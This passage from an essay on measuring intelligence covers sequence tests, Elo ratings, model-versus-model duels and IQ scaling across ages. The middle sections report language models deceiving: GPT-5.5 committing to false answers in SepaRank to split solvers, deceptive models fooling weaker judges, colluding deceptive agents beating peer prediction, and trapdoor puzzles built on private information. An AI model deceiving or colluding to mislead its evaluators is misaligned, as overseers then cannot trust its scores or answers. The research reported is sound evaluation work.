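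They failed the fourth for a different reason. It showed "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb", and the composer's rule started again at "mary". The examinees got no credit for continuing the nursery rhyme, an obvious rival that the search had missed and that was at least as reasonable. Two other certified items also had simpler readings, and removing all three strengthened the correlation between difficulty and success to -0.84. Hernández-Orallo proposes treating the reference model's unaided continuation as another rival. This should catch obvious readings, but not one that only a more able examinee would notice.

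Refusals made it harder to compare the examinees. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused many items, possibly because safety filters wrongly flagged cryptic sequences as attempts to bypass the filters. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model. That model seems to have answered about two fifths of the questions put to Fable 5.1, so the score listed for Fable partly reflects the other model's answers.

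#### What a lead in bits means

The tester can now try to estimate how far ahead an examinee is. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls to two thirds at 129 bits and one third at 190, so its ability is about 160 bits, about 20 more than the composer's. If each bit really doubled the length of the search, Sol would be doing the equivalent of a search about a million times as long as the composer's.

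That conclusion would be a mistake, because the lead depends heavily on the reference model. The same calculation gives a lead of about 15 bits on Phi-4-reasoning's scale and about 43 on Qwen3-8B's, although the second figure extrapolates beyond the hardest item on that scale. Hernández-Orallo argues that the scales differ mainly in their units, as kelvin and rankine do, and abilities on the three scales are close to proportional across all twelve examinees. But this doesn't make small gaps between strong examinees reliable, and the doubling rule can't give the same answer on scales with different units. The examinees' ranking is much more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 between the scales.

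All these figures also come from one kind of task. Every item was a sequence in English, and many drew on Western culture, so an able examinee that had never heard of snooker would be at a disadvantage. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program built on the observation that most IQ questions come in a few formats. Such specialised programs could score reasonably well on some IQ tests without being intelligent more broadly. C-test ONE produces new items on demand, which prevents examinees from memorising the answers, but a developer could still train a model to be unusually good at sequences. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games, grading each one by the simplest description of a strategy that wins it. This would also test planning, provided the rules make it clear who has won.

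## Comparing agents when nobody can check the answers

A tester that cannot check answers can still compare agents, and some comparisons need no answers at all. In chess, for example, the rules determine who wins, so a tester that plays badly can still keep score, even when it is one of the players.

### Ratings from wins and losses

Chess federations summarise results with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. If A's rating is $R_A$ and B's is $R_B$, A's expected score is

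$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent against them, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. Adding 500 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any expected scores, because they depend only on the gap between ratings. Ratings from two separate groups of players therefore can't be compared unless some people have played in both.

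The idea behind the formula is older than the chess ratings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone considered an observer who judges which of two specimens, such as samples of handwriting, is better. The observer's reaction to the same sample varies a little each time, so the worse sample sometimes wins. This happens often if the samples are close in quality and rarely if they differ a lot, so the proportion of wins measures how far apart they are. Thurstone pointed out in *The Measurement of Value* that the method needs no physical measurement. Elo likewise assumed that a chess player's performance varies from game to game, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. A 100-point lead then gives an expected score of 63.8 percent. The formula above gives almost the same result and is easier to calculate.

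A short match says little about a lead of this size. Suppose that the tester will accept a 5 percent chance of calling the examinee stronger when the two are evenly matched, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a true 100-point lead. If there are no draws, the number of games it needs is about

$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36}}{0.64 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 77.$$

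The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 21 |
| 100 | 64% | 77 |
| 50 | 57% | 300 |
| 20 | 53% | 1,870 |

These figures also assume that neither player improves during the match, which is doubtful over 1,870 games if either of them can learn.

#### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo's formula places every player on a single scale, and game results can show that this is wrong. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 points above C, A should score 76 percent against C. If A and C are instead evenly matched over several hundred games, one number per player is not enough to describe them. Thurstone valued his law partly because it allowed checks of this kind.

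In the worst case the results form a cycle, as can happen when agents are ranked by majority vote across environments. Suppose A wins 70 percent of its games against B, B wins 70 percent against C, and C wins 70 percent against A, perhaps because each has a favourite opening that one rival handles badly. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair.

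The ratings also depend on how often each pair plays. If A and B each play C 1,000 times but play each other only 100 times, B's rating ends up about 220 points above A's, because B does well against C and A does badly, even though A wins 70 percent of its games against B. A tester that wants to know whether the examinee would beat it should look at the games between the two of them, and use results against a varied set of opponents to judge which is stronger in general.

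### Agents that set problems for each other

Two agents can turn intellectual work into a contest by setting each other problems. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to one. Each left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of his. Tartaglia had found a method for solving cubic equations when nobody had published one, and all of Fior's problems came down to such equations. One discovery was enough to solve the whole set, so Tartaglia's thirty correct answers are closer to a single success as evidence of greater ability.

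*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) revived the duel for language models. One model, the proposer, writes a short program that accepts or rejects an input, and supplies an input meant to pass. If the program rejects it, the other model, the solver, gets a point. Otherwise the solver sees the program, but not the proposer's input, and looks for one that works. The proposer gets a point if the solver fails, and neither model does if the solver succeeds. A duel has 14 rounds, and the models swap roles after each one. A computer checks the answers by running the program, so nobody has to understand the puzzle.

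Eighteen models fought 918 duels, six for each pair. The results were fairly stable. When Henniger and Poesia ran the same pairing three times with the same model going first, 61 percent of pairings ended the same way every time, and only 18 percent included a win for each model. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five public benchmarks.

However, the ratings measured more than skill at solving problems. GPT-5.4 came first, about 300 points ahead of GPT-5.5, although they solved 99 and 98 percent of the valid puzzles they faced. Nearly all the difference came from setting puzzles, where GPT-5.4 won 60 percent of its rounds and GPT-5.5 won 38 percent. Lower in the ranking, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished about 260 points above a version of GPT-5.5 set to do little reasoning, even though Haiku solved 70 percent of valid puzzles and the GPT-5.5 version solved 89 percent. Haiku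 hardly ever beat anyone with its own puzzles, but it nearly always supplied a correct solution. The GPT-5.5 version got its own puzzles wrong two times in three and lost a point each time. Knowing one's own limits is a useful skill, but a tester who saw only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that Haiku was better at solving problems than the GPT-5.5 version.

#### Private information

A duel stops measuring intelligence if the proposer can ask "What number am I thinking of?" Requiring an answer that a computer can check doesn't solve this. A weak agent could still defeat a strong one by publishing the hash of a random 40-digit number and asking for the number, or by setting a trapdoor problem such as factoring. A tester that sets a trapdoor problem can ignore a failure, but a duel awards points for the opponent's failures, so it rewards agents for setting the problems on which failure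 is the weakest evidence of low intelligence.

The strongest models in *The Token Games* moved in this direction. GPT-5.4 used hashing in 48 percent of its puzzles, and GPT-5.5 used cryptography in 51 percent. In one puzzle, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in a few lines of code, and its opponent failed to solve it.

Henniger and Poesia had each model attempt its own puzzles again without its notes, to test whether they could be solved without inside knowledge. GPT-5.4 had defeated its opponents with 431 puzzles and, judging by their figures, could solve 332 of these without its notes. If only puzzles that passed this test counted, GPT-5.4's success rate as a proposer would fall from 60 to 46 percent, and GPT-5.5's from 38 to 36. GPT-5.4 would still lead, but by about half as much.

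Future duels could award points only for puzzles that a fresh copy of the proposer can solve. This would exclude most secret numbers, although two copies of the same model might well pick the same "random" number. It would not exclude obscure facts that the proposer has memorised. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle around a number from the first block of Bitcoin transactions, and gained no advantage only because its opponent, Claude Opus 4.7, had memorised the number too.

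#### Good solvers and good setters

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rated models separately on writing problems and solving them. Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. The researchers then fitted a formula, with the same form as Elo's, that treats each attempt as a match between a model and a problem. A model's rating as a problem writer was the average difficulty of its problems.

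GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best setter. Grok 4.20 was seventh at solving and last at setting, while the worst solver, a version of Gemini 3 Flash configured to do little reasoning, was the eighth-best setter. Counting both skills equally put Gemini 3.1 Pro first overall, but GPT-5.4 would lead if solving counted for more than about 74 percent of the score. The margins of error overlap, so neither lead is secure.

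All the models had difficulty writing hard problems. Every solver correctly answered the same 39 percent of the 559 valid problems, so those problems could not help rank the solvers. But the contest became harder as better models joined. Of the problems set by the two newest models, 28 percent were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8 percent of the other problems.

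Unlike *The Token Games*, this contest needs a judge. When any solver disagrees with the setter's answer, GPT-5.4, itself a contestant, decides whether the problem is sound and which answer is correct. Xu and colleagues repeated this step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The two judges agreed 97.5 percent of the time on whether to keep a problem, and almost always chose the same answer. This agreement is reassuring for these 19 models, but both judges were among the strongest models. If a much more able model joined and was the only one to solve a problem correctly, the judge might accept the majority's wrong answer.

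### Rewarding questions that divide a group

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do without a judge. In its contest, SepaRank, a proposer asks a yes-or-no question and commits in advance to an answer. Each of several solvers then reports a probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer's reward depends on how widely these probabilities are spread. The solvers get a Brier score, so each does best by reporting what it believes about the committed answer.

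Suppose five solvers report 90, 90, 80, 30 and 10 percent. The variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean of 60 percent, is 0.112, and the proposer does well. If the question is whether the proposer is thinking of an odd number, sensible solvers will all say 50 percent, so the variance is zero and the proposer earns nothing. This is how SepaRank is meant to discourage questions that depend on private information.

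It doesn't do so completely. For example, one model asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list of five names. Solvers that answered about their own names would split into confident yeses and confident noes, which would earn the proposer a large reward for a question that required no intelligence to ask or answer. In a later experiment, GPT-5.5 noticed that another proposer seemed to commit to whichever answer was true of that proposer's own name, and used this to predict the answer.

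Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. In one version, the questions were in ordinary English. In another, the proposer wrote a program and committed to what it would output, so the researchers could check afterwards whether that answer was true. The resulting scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on a set of established benchmarks. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.99, and the scores were often too uncertain to separate models ranked close together.

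#### What false answers do to the scores

In the program version, 87 percent of committed answers matched the program's output. Those that didn't match earned the proposer 2.4 times as much on average as those that did. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and was the least honest proposer, sometimes giving true and false answers to the same kind of question. In another game, a model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer.

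A false answer can divide the solvers into those that trust the proposer and those that suspect a trick. If the proposer has committed to 0 for a program that will output 1, a solver that works out the correct output and reports 95 percent for 1 gets a penalty of about 0.90. A solver that says 50 percent without trying to run the program gets only 0.25, so the scoring penalizes the solver that did the work more heavily.

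Some of the 2.4 may be due to complicated programs, which divide solvers more and also make the proposer more likely to get the output wrong by mistake. The average therefore doesn't show how much a deliberate lie would earn. But GPT-5.5's changing answers to similar questions look more like a tactic than a series of mistakes.

Bluffing and seeing through bluffs are arguably part of intelligence, since both require a model of other minds, so it is fair for a test of strategic skill to reward them. But a test of general ability that rewards them has a serious problem, because two equally able agents can get different scores if one is unwilling to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than expected in the program version. It committed to the true output 97.5 percent of the time, and nearly all of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the calculation to its opponents.

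The correlation of 0.94 doesn't remove this doubt. It shows that SepaRank ranks models much as ordinary benchmarks do, over a range where those benchmarks still work and a tester has less need of SepaRank. An agent beyond that range could score high because it is more able or because it is better at misleading the others, and the tester could no longer use the benchmarks to find out which. Running the program and refusing to reward false answers would easily fix this in the program version, but in the English version someone would have to know which answers are false.

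### Judges that are weaker than the models they judge

Developers often have one language model grade another's open-ended answers. This is inexpensive, but a judge less able than the examinee has much the same difficulty as a person marking a paper better than they could write. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested what happens when the examinee also tries to mislead the judge. They told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the judge's scores could identify the honest ones. When the deceptive models had 5 to 20 times as many parameters as the judge, the scores identified the honest copies less accurately than random guessing.

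They compared this with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps a third party to predict what other agents will say. One agent is the source, another is the target, and a language model called the expert makes the prediction. The expert first gives the probability of the target's answer $A_t$ without help, and then again after reading the source's answer $A_s$. The source's score is

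$$\log_2 P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log_2 P(A_t).$$

Suppose a question has four options and the expert has no idea which one the target will choose, so it gives each a probability of 0.25. After reading the source's reasoning, it raises the probability of the option the target chose to 0.5. The source earns $\log_2 0.5 - \log_2 0.25 = 1$ bit. If the reasoning had misled the expert into lowering that probability to 0.125, the source would have lost 1 bit, and vague reasoning that left it at 0.25 would have earned nothing. Nobody has to know which option is correct to calculate these scores. Every agent takes a turn as source and as target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

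Qiu and colleagues argue that this does not reward agents for agreeing with the majority. A well-informed agent can help to predict the mistakes of others, they say, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. A poorly informed agent is less useful because it can't help to predict what a better-informed one knows. They also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so that honest answers had no majority to agree with, and found a similar pattern.

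#### How a very small expert did

The main experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The researchers hid the answer keys from the scoring process and used them only to check its results. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The expert that helped correct it had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many, yet the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of peer prediction recovered less.

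Peer prediction also continued to separate honest from deceptive models when they were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it often worked better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, who learns little from an informant if they can work out the case alone, but otherwise depends heavily on whether the informant is honest. The formula fits this explanation, because an expert that already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.9 can award at most 0.15 bits, whereas one that starts at 0.25 can award up to 2.

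The improvement was uneven, though. When the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, an expert with 1.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 77 percent of questions, but an expert with 3 billion from the same family did so on only 44 percent. A tester would need to try several experts on questions whose answers it knows before relying on one.

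Telling an honest agent from a deceptive one of equal ability is also easier than telling which of two honest agents is more able. Larger models tended to get higher peer prediction scores, and across subjects the correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.5. But it was 0.80 for mathematics, close to zero for the humanities and -0.56 for general knowledge. The method therefore worked best in a field where the tester often has other ways of checking answers. For individual answers, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter expert had a slightly negative correlation with correctness, while those of a judge of the same size, grading models mostly smaller than itself, had a correlation of 0.24. A judge seems to be the better choice when it is at least as able as the examinees, and peer prediction when the judge is far less able. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which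 one method overtakes the other may be different for current models.

#### Why two agents are not enough

In the ideal case, a tester can't use peer prediction to compare itself directly with an examinee. If the expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' theorem implies that the tester's answer raises the probability of the examinee's answer by the same factor as the examinee's raises the probability of the tester's, so the two always give each other equal scores. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often worked with two participants, but this must depend on something outside the ideal case, such as inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities.

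A third agent can break the tie. Suppose A's and B's answers give 1 bit of information about each other, A's and C's also give 1 bit, and B's and C's give only half a bit. A's total is then 2 bits, while B and C each have 1.5. This is evidence that A is the best informed of the three, provided the agents are not just making the same mistakes.

#### Shared beliefs and collusion

Under peer prediction, an agent provably cannot expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest and all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. This makes honesty an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected reward.

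Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people and models don't all begin with the same beliefs. They prove a weaker guarantee for agents whose beliefs differ by a limited amount, as long as there are enough agents and experts and they are a representative sample of one population. The number needed can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one agent's answer can change the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.7, and any two agents' beliefs differ by at most the same factor. To be 95 percent sure that no agent can expect to gain more than about 0.14 bits by lying, their formula requires nearly 1,500 agents and as many experts. Many of their experiments used four agents and one expert, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but the good results are evidence that the method can work in practice.

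The guarantee also covers only one agent lying at a time. If several collude, each can make the others' false answers easier to predict. In a test with four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored better. With a much smaller expert, of 360 million parameters, honest agents still scored better when half the agents were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. Copies of the same agent can cause this problem without colluding, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If a tester compares itself with three copies of one examinee, it may get the lowest score on the questions that only it answered correctly.

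## Comparing scores across ages

If both agents have already taken an intelligence test, as many people have, comparing their scores would save the tester work. But these tests usually score people against others of the same age, so the scores don't show which of two people of different ages can solve harder problems. For example, an eight-year-old girl with an IQ of 130 is ahead of nearly all eight-year-olds, while her 25-year-old teacher with an IQ of 100 is average for an adult, yet the teacher can probably solve harder problems.

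### Mental age and the ratio IQ

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905. They arranged its thirty tasks in order of difficulty and matched them to what typical children could do at each age. Riot IQ's *What Is Mental Age?* explains that their 1908 revision made the link to age explicit, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical eight-year-old was at the mental level of eight. The phrase "mental age" came from Binet's American translators, and Binet resisted reading the scores so literally.

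Mental age does let a tester compare children of different ages. If a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old both have a mental age of nine, they did about equally well on the test. It doesn't show how far ahead or behind each child is for their age, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, used this ratio, multiplied by 100, in his 1916 version of Binet's test:

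$$\text{ratio IQ} = \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{actual age}} \times 100$$

The six-year-old has an IQ of 150 and the twelve-year-old has an IQ of 75, although the children did equally well.

Stern wanted the ratio to work this way, and described the IQ in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* as a kind of constant that does not depend on how a child's actual performance changes with age. An ordinary child solves harder problems every year but keeps an IQ of 100. The ratio therefore removes the growth a tester would need to know about to compare a child with an adult.

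Ratio IQ also stops making sense once average scores stop rising with age. If they level off at 16, an average 40-year-old has a mental age of 16 and a ratio IQ of 40, which will fall to 20 by the age of 80 even if nothing about the person changes. Test makers got round this by dividing every adult's mental age by the same number, but they had to choose that number. An adult with a mental age of 14 has an IQ of 100 if the divisor is 14 and about 88 if it is 16. Psychologists did not agree on when scores levelled off. Decroly, in *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, reported that scores on American group tests levelled off at 13 or 14, and contrasted this with the work of Cyril Burt in London, who had devised tests for 16-year-olds.

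Terman extended Binet's test from teenagers up to "superior adults", according to Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*. A mental age of nine describes what an average nine-year-old can do, but the average person doesn't perform like a superior adult at any age, so a mental age of 22 is only a label for a high score.

Even among children, the same ratio can put children of different ages at different ranks among their peers. Suppose that mental ages have a standard deviation of 1 year among five-year-olds and 1.2 years among twelve-year-olds, which is 20 and 10 IQ points respectively. An IQ of 120 would then put a five-year-old in the top sixth of their age group, but a twelve-year-old in about the top fortieth.

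### The army's average mental age of 13

During the First World War, psychologists tested more than 1.7 million American soldiers. They converted the scores into mental ages and reported that the average for white draftees was 13.08 years. Many people took this to mean that the average American had the mind of a child, and some wondered whether democracy could work.

The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked this conclusion in a series of six articles in *The New Republic*. Lippmann (1922) argued in *The Mental Age Of Americans* that average adult intelligence cannot be less than average adult intelligence. He wrote that anyone who knew what mental age meant would find the claim as silly as writing that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long".

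The average draftee's mental age of 13.08 looked low mainly because people compared it with Terman's standard. Terman had set the average adult's mental age at 16 after testing a few hundred adults. By that standard, the average draftee would have an IQ of 82, well below the average adult's. The army had tested far more men than Terman, so it was more reasonable to conclude that his standard was too high.

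Lippmann's comparison doesn't refute every version of the claim. Mental age compares adults with children, and the average adult could, without contradiction, do no better on a test than the average 13-year-old. That would mean scores on the test stop rising at about 13, which might be a reason to doubt that it measures what adults are good at. Boring (1923), in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low, and suggested that they had taken longer than others to gain their professional skills. To find out whether adults did no better than 13-year-olds, psychologists would have had to give both groups the same test under the same conditions.

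Terman replied to Lippmann in December 1922, mostly with satire. Lippmann had written that a tester who could really measure intelligence would have more power than any intellectual had held since theocracy. Terman pretended to be alarmed that psychologists were plotting to gain such power.

Lippmann made a more serious objection in the second article of the series, *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922). He pointed out that scores look like measurements of length because they are numbers, but a foot rule measures the same quality in soldiers as in a heap of bricks. To compare a child with an adult, a tester needs units that mean the same thing for both, and neither mental age nor ratio IQ provides them.

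### Deviation IQ

Modern tests have mostly replaced the ratio with the deviation IQ, which describes a person's standing among people of the same age:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x - M}{S}$$

Here $x$ is the person's score, and $M$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of scores at that person's age. An adult with an average score for their age now has an IQ of 100, whether they are 25 or 80. If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 130 puts a person in the top 2.3 percent of their age group.

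This fixes the problems with the ratio but still can't rank people of different ages, because the result depends on the comparison group as well as the performance. Harrison (2019), in *Comparing Age- and Grade-Based Norms on the Woodcock-Johnson III Normative Update*, scored the same 14 sets of answers twice, once against people aged 18 to 29 and once against people in their first years of higher education. The standard scores were significantly lower against the students.

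To compare the girl with her teacher, the tester has to reverse the formula and find both their scores on a scale that covers both ages. Suppose, for illustration, that eight-year-olds average 485 with a standard deviation of 12, and 25-year-olds average 520 with a standard deviation of 15. The girl is two standard deviations above the average for her age, so her score is $485 + 2 \times 12 = 509$. The teacher's score is 520.

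| Person | IQ | Score on the common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average eight-year-old | 100 | 485 |
| The girl | 130 | 509 |
| Eight-year-old level with the teacher | 144 | 520 |
| 25-year-old level with the girl | 89 | 509 |
| The teacher | 100 | 520 |
| 25-year-old as far ahead for their age as the girl | 130 | 550 |

The girl would outscore about 23 percent of 25-year-olds. About one eight-year-old in 570 would outscore the teacher. If the tester picked an eight-year-old and a 25-year-old at random, the child would score higher about 3 percent of the time.

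The IQs are more useful for predicting who will be more able later. If the girl keeps the same standing among people of her age, she will score 550 at 25, which is 30 points above her teacher's present score. But very high or low IQs tend to move towards the average. If IQs at 8 and 25 have a correlation of 0.7, her expected IQ at 25 is 121 and her expected score is 541. People who call a bright child more intelligent than an adult may be making a prediction like this, which doesn't describe what the child can do now.

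### Building a common scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the simplest formula for putting children and adults on one scale. It is an item response model, meaning that it gives the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The person's ability is $\theta$ and the question's difficulty is $b$, both in the same units. If they are equal, the person has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit above difficulty and 27 percent if it is one unit below. This is Elo's formula for chess in different units, with a question in place of the opponent.

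The model allows a tester to compare questions without knowing how able the people answering them are. Suppose someone gets exactly one of two questions right. According to the formula, the chance that it was question 1 is

$$\frac{e^{-b_1}}{e^{-b_1} + e^{-b_2}},$$

and $\theta$ has dropped out. If question 2 is one unit harder, then among people who get only one of the two right, 73 percent should get question 1 right, whether they are children or professors. Children and adults should therefore give the same estimate of the gap in difficulty. If they don't, the model is wrong for those questions.

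An eight-year-old and a 25-year-old can't usefully take the same test, because most questions would be too hard for one or too easy for the other. Instead, test makers give neighbouring age groups some of the same questions and use these to link the groups in a chain. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial for a statistics package, traces this method to Thurstone's work in 1925 and shows how to do it with the Rasch model.

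Suppose seven-year-olds answer questions 1 to 30 and nine-year-olds answer questions 21 to 50. The tester analyses each group separately and sets each group's average ability at zero. The ten shared questions have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the younger group's scale and -0.3 on the older group's. Since the questions are the same, the two zeros must be 1.5 units apart, so the average nine-year-old is 1.5 units ahead of the average seven-year-old.

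Each link adds some error. If a chain has nine links with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1 units, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.3 units. Errors in the same direction accumulate faster. If every link overstates the older group's lead by 0.05 units, the chain overstates it by 0.45.

#### The Woodcock-Johnson W score

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American set of tests of intelligence and school achievement, report a score of this kind called W. *WJ IV Tests of Achievement Alternate-Forms Equivalence*, by LaForte and McGrew, describes how the publisher used Rasch methods to put pools of 100 to 600 questions on common scales for the fourth edition's achievement tests. A person whose W score is 10 points above a question's difficulty has a 75 percent chance of getting it right, and a person 20 points above has a 90 percent chance. If the figures for the girl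 and her teacher were W scores, she would have about a 23 percent chance of getting a question right if her teacher had a 50 percent chance.

*WJ-IV W_score functions*, an anonymous spreadsheet, notes that the publisher sets the average ten-year-old's score at 500, but it also treats W scores as amounts one can divide to find what percentage higher one person scored than another. Only the difference in points is meaningful, because the percentage depends on the choice of 500. The teacher's 520 is 11 points, or about 2 percent, higher than the girl's 509. If the publisher had chosen 100 for ten-year-olds, the scores would be 120 and 109, still 11 points apart but now a difference of about 10 percent, although neither person's chance of answering any question correctly would have changed.

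LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, describe how the publisher made the norms for the fifth edition. The researchers tested 5,837 people aged from under 3 to over 90. The full set of 60 tests would have taken too long, so each person took about a third of them and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. For every age, they worked out the median W score and how widely scores spread around it. They use these figures to calculate a person's standard score, which works like a deviation IQ. The W score is on a common scale and is calculated before this adjustment for age, so an examiner can use it to compare people of different ages.

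However, the averages at each age don't come from the data alone. The team checked whether each curve matched what theory predicted about growth and decline, and whether it rose to a single peak and then fell, and they adjusted the curves that did not. When they had to choose between a theoretically sensible curve and a good fit to the sample, they chose the sensible curve, because any sample represents the population imperfectly. This is a reasonable way to remove sampling error, but it means the finished curves can't be independent evidence that each ability has a single peak.

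### Whether the test measures the same thing at every age

Comparing scores across ages assumes measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whatever group they belong to. This assumption can easily fail. A question about filling in a tax return, for example, would be easier for an adult than for a child who reasons equally well.

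ROAR, a set of online reading tests from Stanford University, gives an opposite example. When its developers fitted the Rasch model to a vocabulary test, they dropped some words that were harder for secondary pupils than for elementary pupils of the same ability. Using those words to link the two groups' scores would have made the older pupils look less able than they were.

For whole tests, researchers usually check invariance with a formula that relates a person's score to an underlying ability:

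$$\text{score} = \tau + \lambda\,\eta + \text{error}$$

The ability is $\eta$. The loading $\lambda$ shows how many points the score rises for each extra unit of ability, and the intercept $\tau$ is the score that somebody with an ability of zero should expect. Researchers then apply three increasingly strict checks:

- Configural invariance requires the same tests to go with the same abilities in every group.
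- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts.

Comparing a child's score with an adult's requires scalar invariance. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 1 for both age groups, but an intercept of 100 for children and 105 for adults, because adults have had more years to come across the words. A child and an adult who both have an ability of 10 will score 110 and 115, a gap of 5 points despite their equal ability. Checking the loadings would not reveal the difference in intercepts that causes this gap.

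Wu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson V Assessments*, examined 57 of the new edition's tests across five age groups, from 6–9 to 50 and over. A model with the same ten broad abilities fitted every group. Requiring equal loadings at all ages raised a standard measure of misfit by 0.017, within the usual limit of 0.03. Requiring them across genders or across ethnic groups raised it by only 0.001. Wu and colleagues did not test intercepts because of the number of tests involved. Their study therefore supports the claim that the Woodcock-Johnson measures similar abilities at different ages, but does not show whether equal scores mean equal ability. Most of the researchers have links to the test or its publisher.

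Some tests also seem to measure different abilities at different ages. In one, the examinee studies a picture and then taps parts of it in a given order. Before the researchers required loadings to be equal across age groups, this test had a loading of 0.38 on working memory among 10- to 14-year-olds and 0.60 among 15- to 19-year-olds. Its loading on fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, fell from 0.39 to 0.17. The older group may rely more on remembering the instructions and less on working them out.

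No statistical check can rule out a change that affects every question equally, because these checks only find questions that are affected differently from the rest. If adults found all the shared questions a little harder because they had not sat an exam for years, their results would look the same as if they were less able. To detect a general shift like this, the tester would need other evidence, such as how well the adults do after a few weeks of practice.

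### When a test is too easy

A test also stops separating people once they get nearly everything right. Suppose it has 20 equally difficult questions. The Rasch formula gives somebody 3 units above that difficulty a 38 percent chance of a perfect score, and somebody 6 units above it a 95 percent chance. A perfect score is good evidence that a person is far above the questions, but it doesn't show how far. The model's best estimate of the person's ability is infinite, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely.

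A test for eight-year-olds may have few questions hard enough for gifted children, a problem known as a ceiling. The solution, called above-level testing, is to give them a test for older people, which spreads out the scores of children who all reached the top of their own age group's test. In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving the SAT, an American university entrance test, to children of 12 and 13 who were exceptionally good at mathematics.

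Above-level testing also avoids most of the difficulty of building a common scale, because the child and the older students answer the same questions. If a 12-year-old scores 650 in mathematics and a 17-year-old scores 550 on the same test, the 12-year-old did better, without any adjustment for age. The result is especially convincing because the 17-year-old has had five more years of school. If the younger child had scored lower, the tester could not tell whether the cause was less ability or less teaching.

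### Abilities that peak at different ages

Mental abilities peak at different ages, which limits how well a single scale for intelligence can work. In 2015 the psychologists Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine combined older data from standard intelligence tests with results from nearly 50,000 people who took tests online. Speed at simple mental tasks peaked at about 18 or 19, and short-term memory at about 25. People were best at reading emotions in their forties or fifties, and online participants' vocabulary was still growing in their sixties.

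The new Woodcock-Johnson norms show a similar pattern. LaForte and colleagues report that fluid reasoning starts to fall between about 25 and 30, while knowledge peaks later and holds up well into old age.

Researchers agree much less about when each ability peaks. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak at 22 for executive function, which includes planning and self-control, at 28 for memory of events and at 34 for working memory. According to the paper, the true peak for memory may be different because some people reached the ceiling of the memory test. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, a 2024 study of Finns aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before 20, and working memory held steady or rose through adulthood. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026), which followed 14,389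 adults in three groups, found no clear fall in memory until after 50, although other abilities began to fall in the early thirties.

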